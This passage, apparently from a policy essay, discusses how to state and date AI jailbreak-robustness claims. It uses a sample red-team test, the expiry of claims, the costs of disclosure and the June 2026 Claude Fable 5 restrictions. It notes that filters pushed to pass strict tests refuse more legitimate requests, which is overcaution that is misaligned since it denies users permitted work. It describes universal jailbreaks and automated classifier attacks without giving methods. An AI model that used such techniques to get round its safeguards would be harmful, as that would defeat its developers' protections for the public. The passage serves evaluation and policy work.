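> In September 2026, 12 paid testers with jailbreak experience each attacked Larch 2, version 2.3, for 40 hours. They knew the filter's general design and adapted their attacks to it. They used ordinary accounts, which the developer had promised to keep open, and could each spend $2,000 on other AI tools. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on at least 30 of 40 cyberattack requests. Together they got useful answers to 14 of the requests. Nine of the 12 had found a universal jailbreak in an older version in the same time. If other attackers resemble these testers and work independently, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 22% of them would find one in Larch 2 within 40 hours. The test did not cover longer campaigns, teams working together or attackers with access to the model's internals. The claim expires on December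 31, 2026, or when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

This claim is much longer than "withstood 480 hours," but a buyer can use it. A company worried about bored teenagers may find it reassuring, and one that expects organized criminals can see that nobody tested for them. The developer could publish the remaining details in Kaur's reporting template, or add an attack-potential score like those in the Common Criteria.

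The claim also has to define success, because people may disagree about it later. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Claude Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. With a published threshold, such as 30 of 40 requests, others could check such an announcement.

### When a claim expires

A robustness claim describes one version of a system at one time, and new versions come out quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. If a claim about Fable 5 had been valid for six months, two newer versions would have come out before it expired.

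Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The company wanted fewer false alarms and continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been sensible, but the results of a biology test from July, such as FAR.AI's, no longer describe the system people use.

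Besides changes to the model or its safeguards, several events should lead to a new test:

- Someone publishes a new attack method, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its automated attack on classifiers.
- A stronger open model appears. Attackers can run it without safeguards and use it to write attacks, so the capability gap in the old test no longer applies.
- The developer adds tools, longer conversations or new kinds of input, which give attackers more ways in.
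- The price or terms of access change, which puts old cost estimates out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens, a fifth less than for Fable 5.
- An attack succeeds in real use that the test should have found.

A new test can sometimes be smaller than a full campaign. Rerunning old jailbreaks, as OpenAI does, takes little effort and shows whether an update has made the model vulnerable to them again. But this is a static test, so it cannot renew a claim about adaptive attackers.

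A claim can also become too pessimistic as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behavior would score zero.

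### The costs of disclosure and of more testing

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method to keep the system secure, and a working jailbreak can do harm as soon as it is public. The number of testers, their hours, their access and the test date would help attackers much less. The riskiest figure to publish is probably the time needed to break a particular safeguard, since attackers who learn that one kind of request can be jailbroken in ten minutes know where to start. A developer could give that figure to a regulator or outside evaluator and publish it after fixing the weakness.

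Clymer and colleagues point out that if a developer withholds a description of its safeguards from the red team but publishes it at launch, real attackers start with an advantage that the testers lacked.

Each improvement in the claim costs more than the last. To lower the upper limit for Larch 2 from 22% to 1%, the developer would need 299 testers to fail instead of 12. At 40 hours each and $100 an hour, that would raise the bill from $48,000 to about $1.2 million. By the end of testing, the version under test might be out of date. A fixed minimum, such as FAR.AI's standard, is much cheaper, but can only identify systems that are clearly too weak.

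Demanding perfect results would be worse. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a rule that allowed no such jailbreaks would exclude all of those systems. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Developers can also pass a strict test by making their systems refuse more legitimate requests, and Anthropic's first prototype refused many of them.

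The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 involved all of these costs. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak behind the order got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic called it an edge case involving routine defensive work.

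The Decoder reports that the new filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government gained some assurance because its own AI laboratory tested the filter and Anthropic agreed to look for further flaws and report malicious use. Whether this justified almost three weeks without the model depends on how much the jailbreak would have helped a real attacker, which can't be determined from the 99% figure or the existence of a jailbreak.
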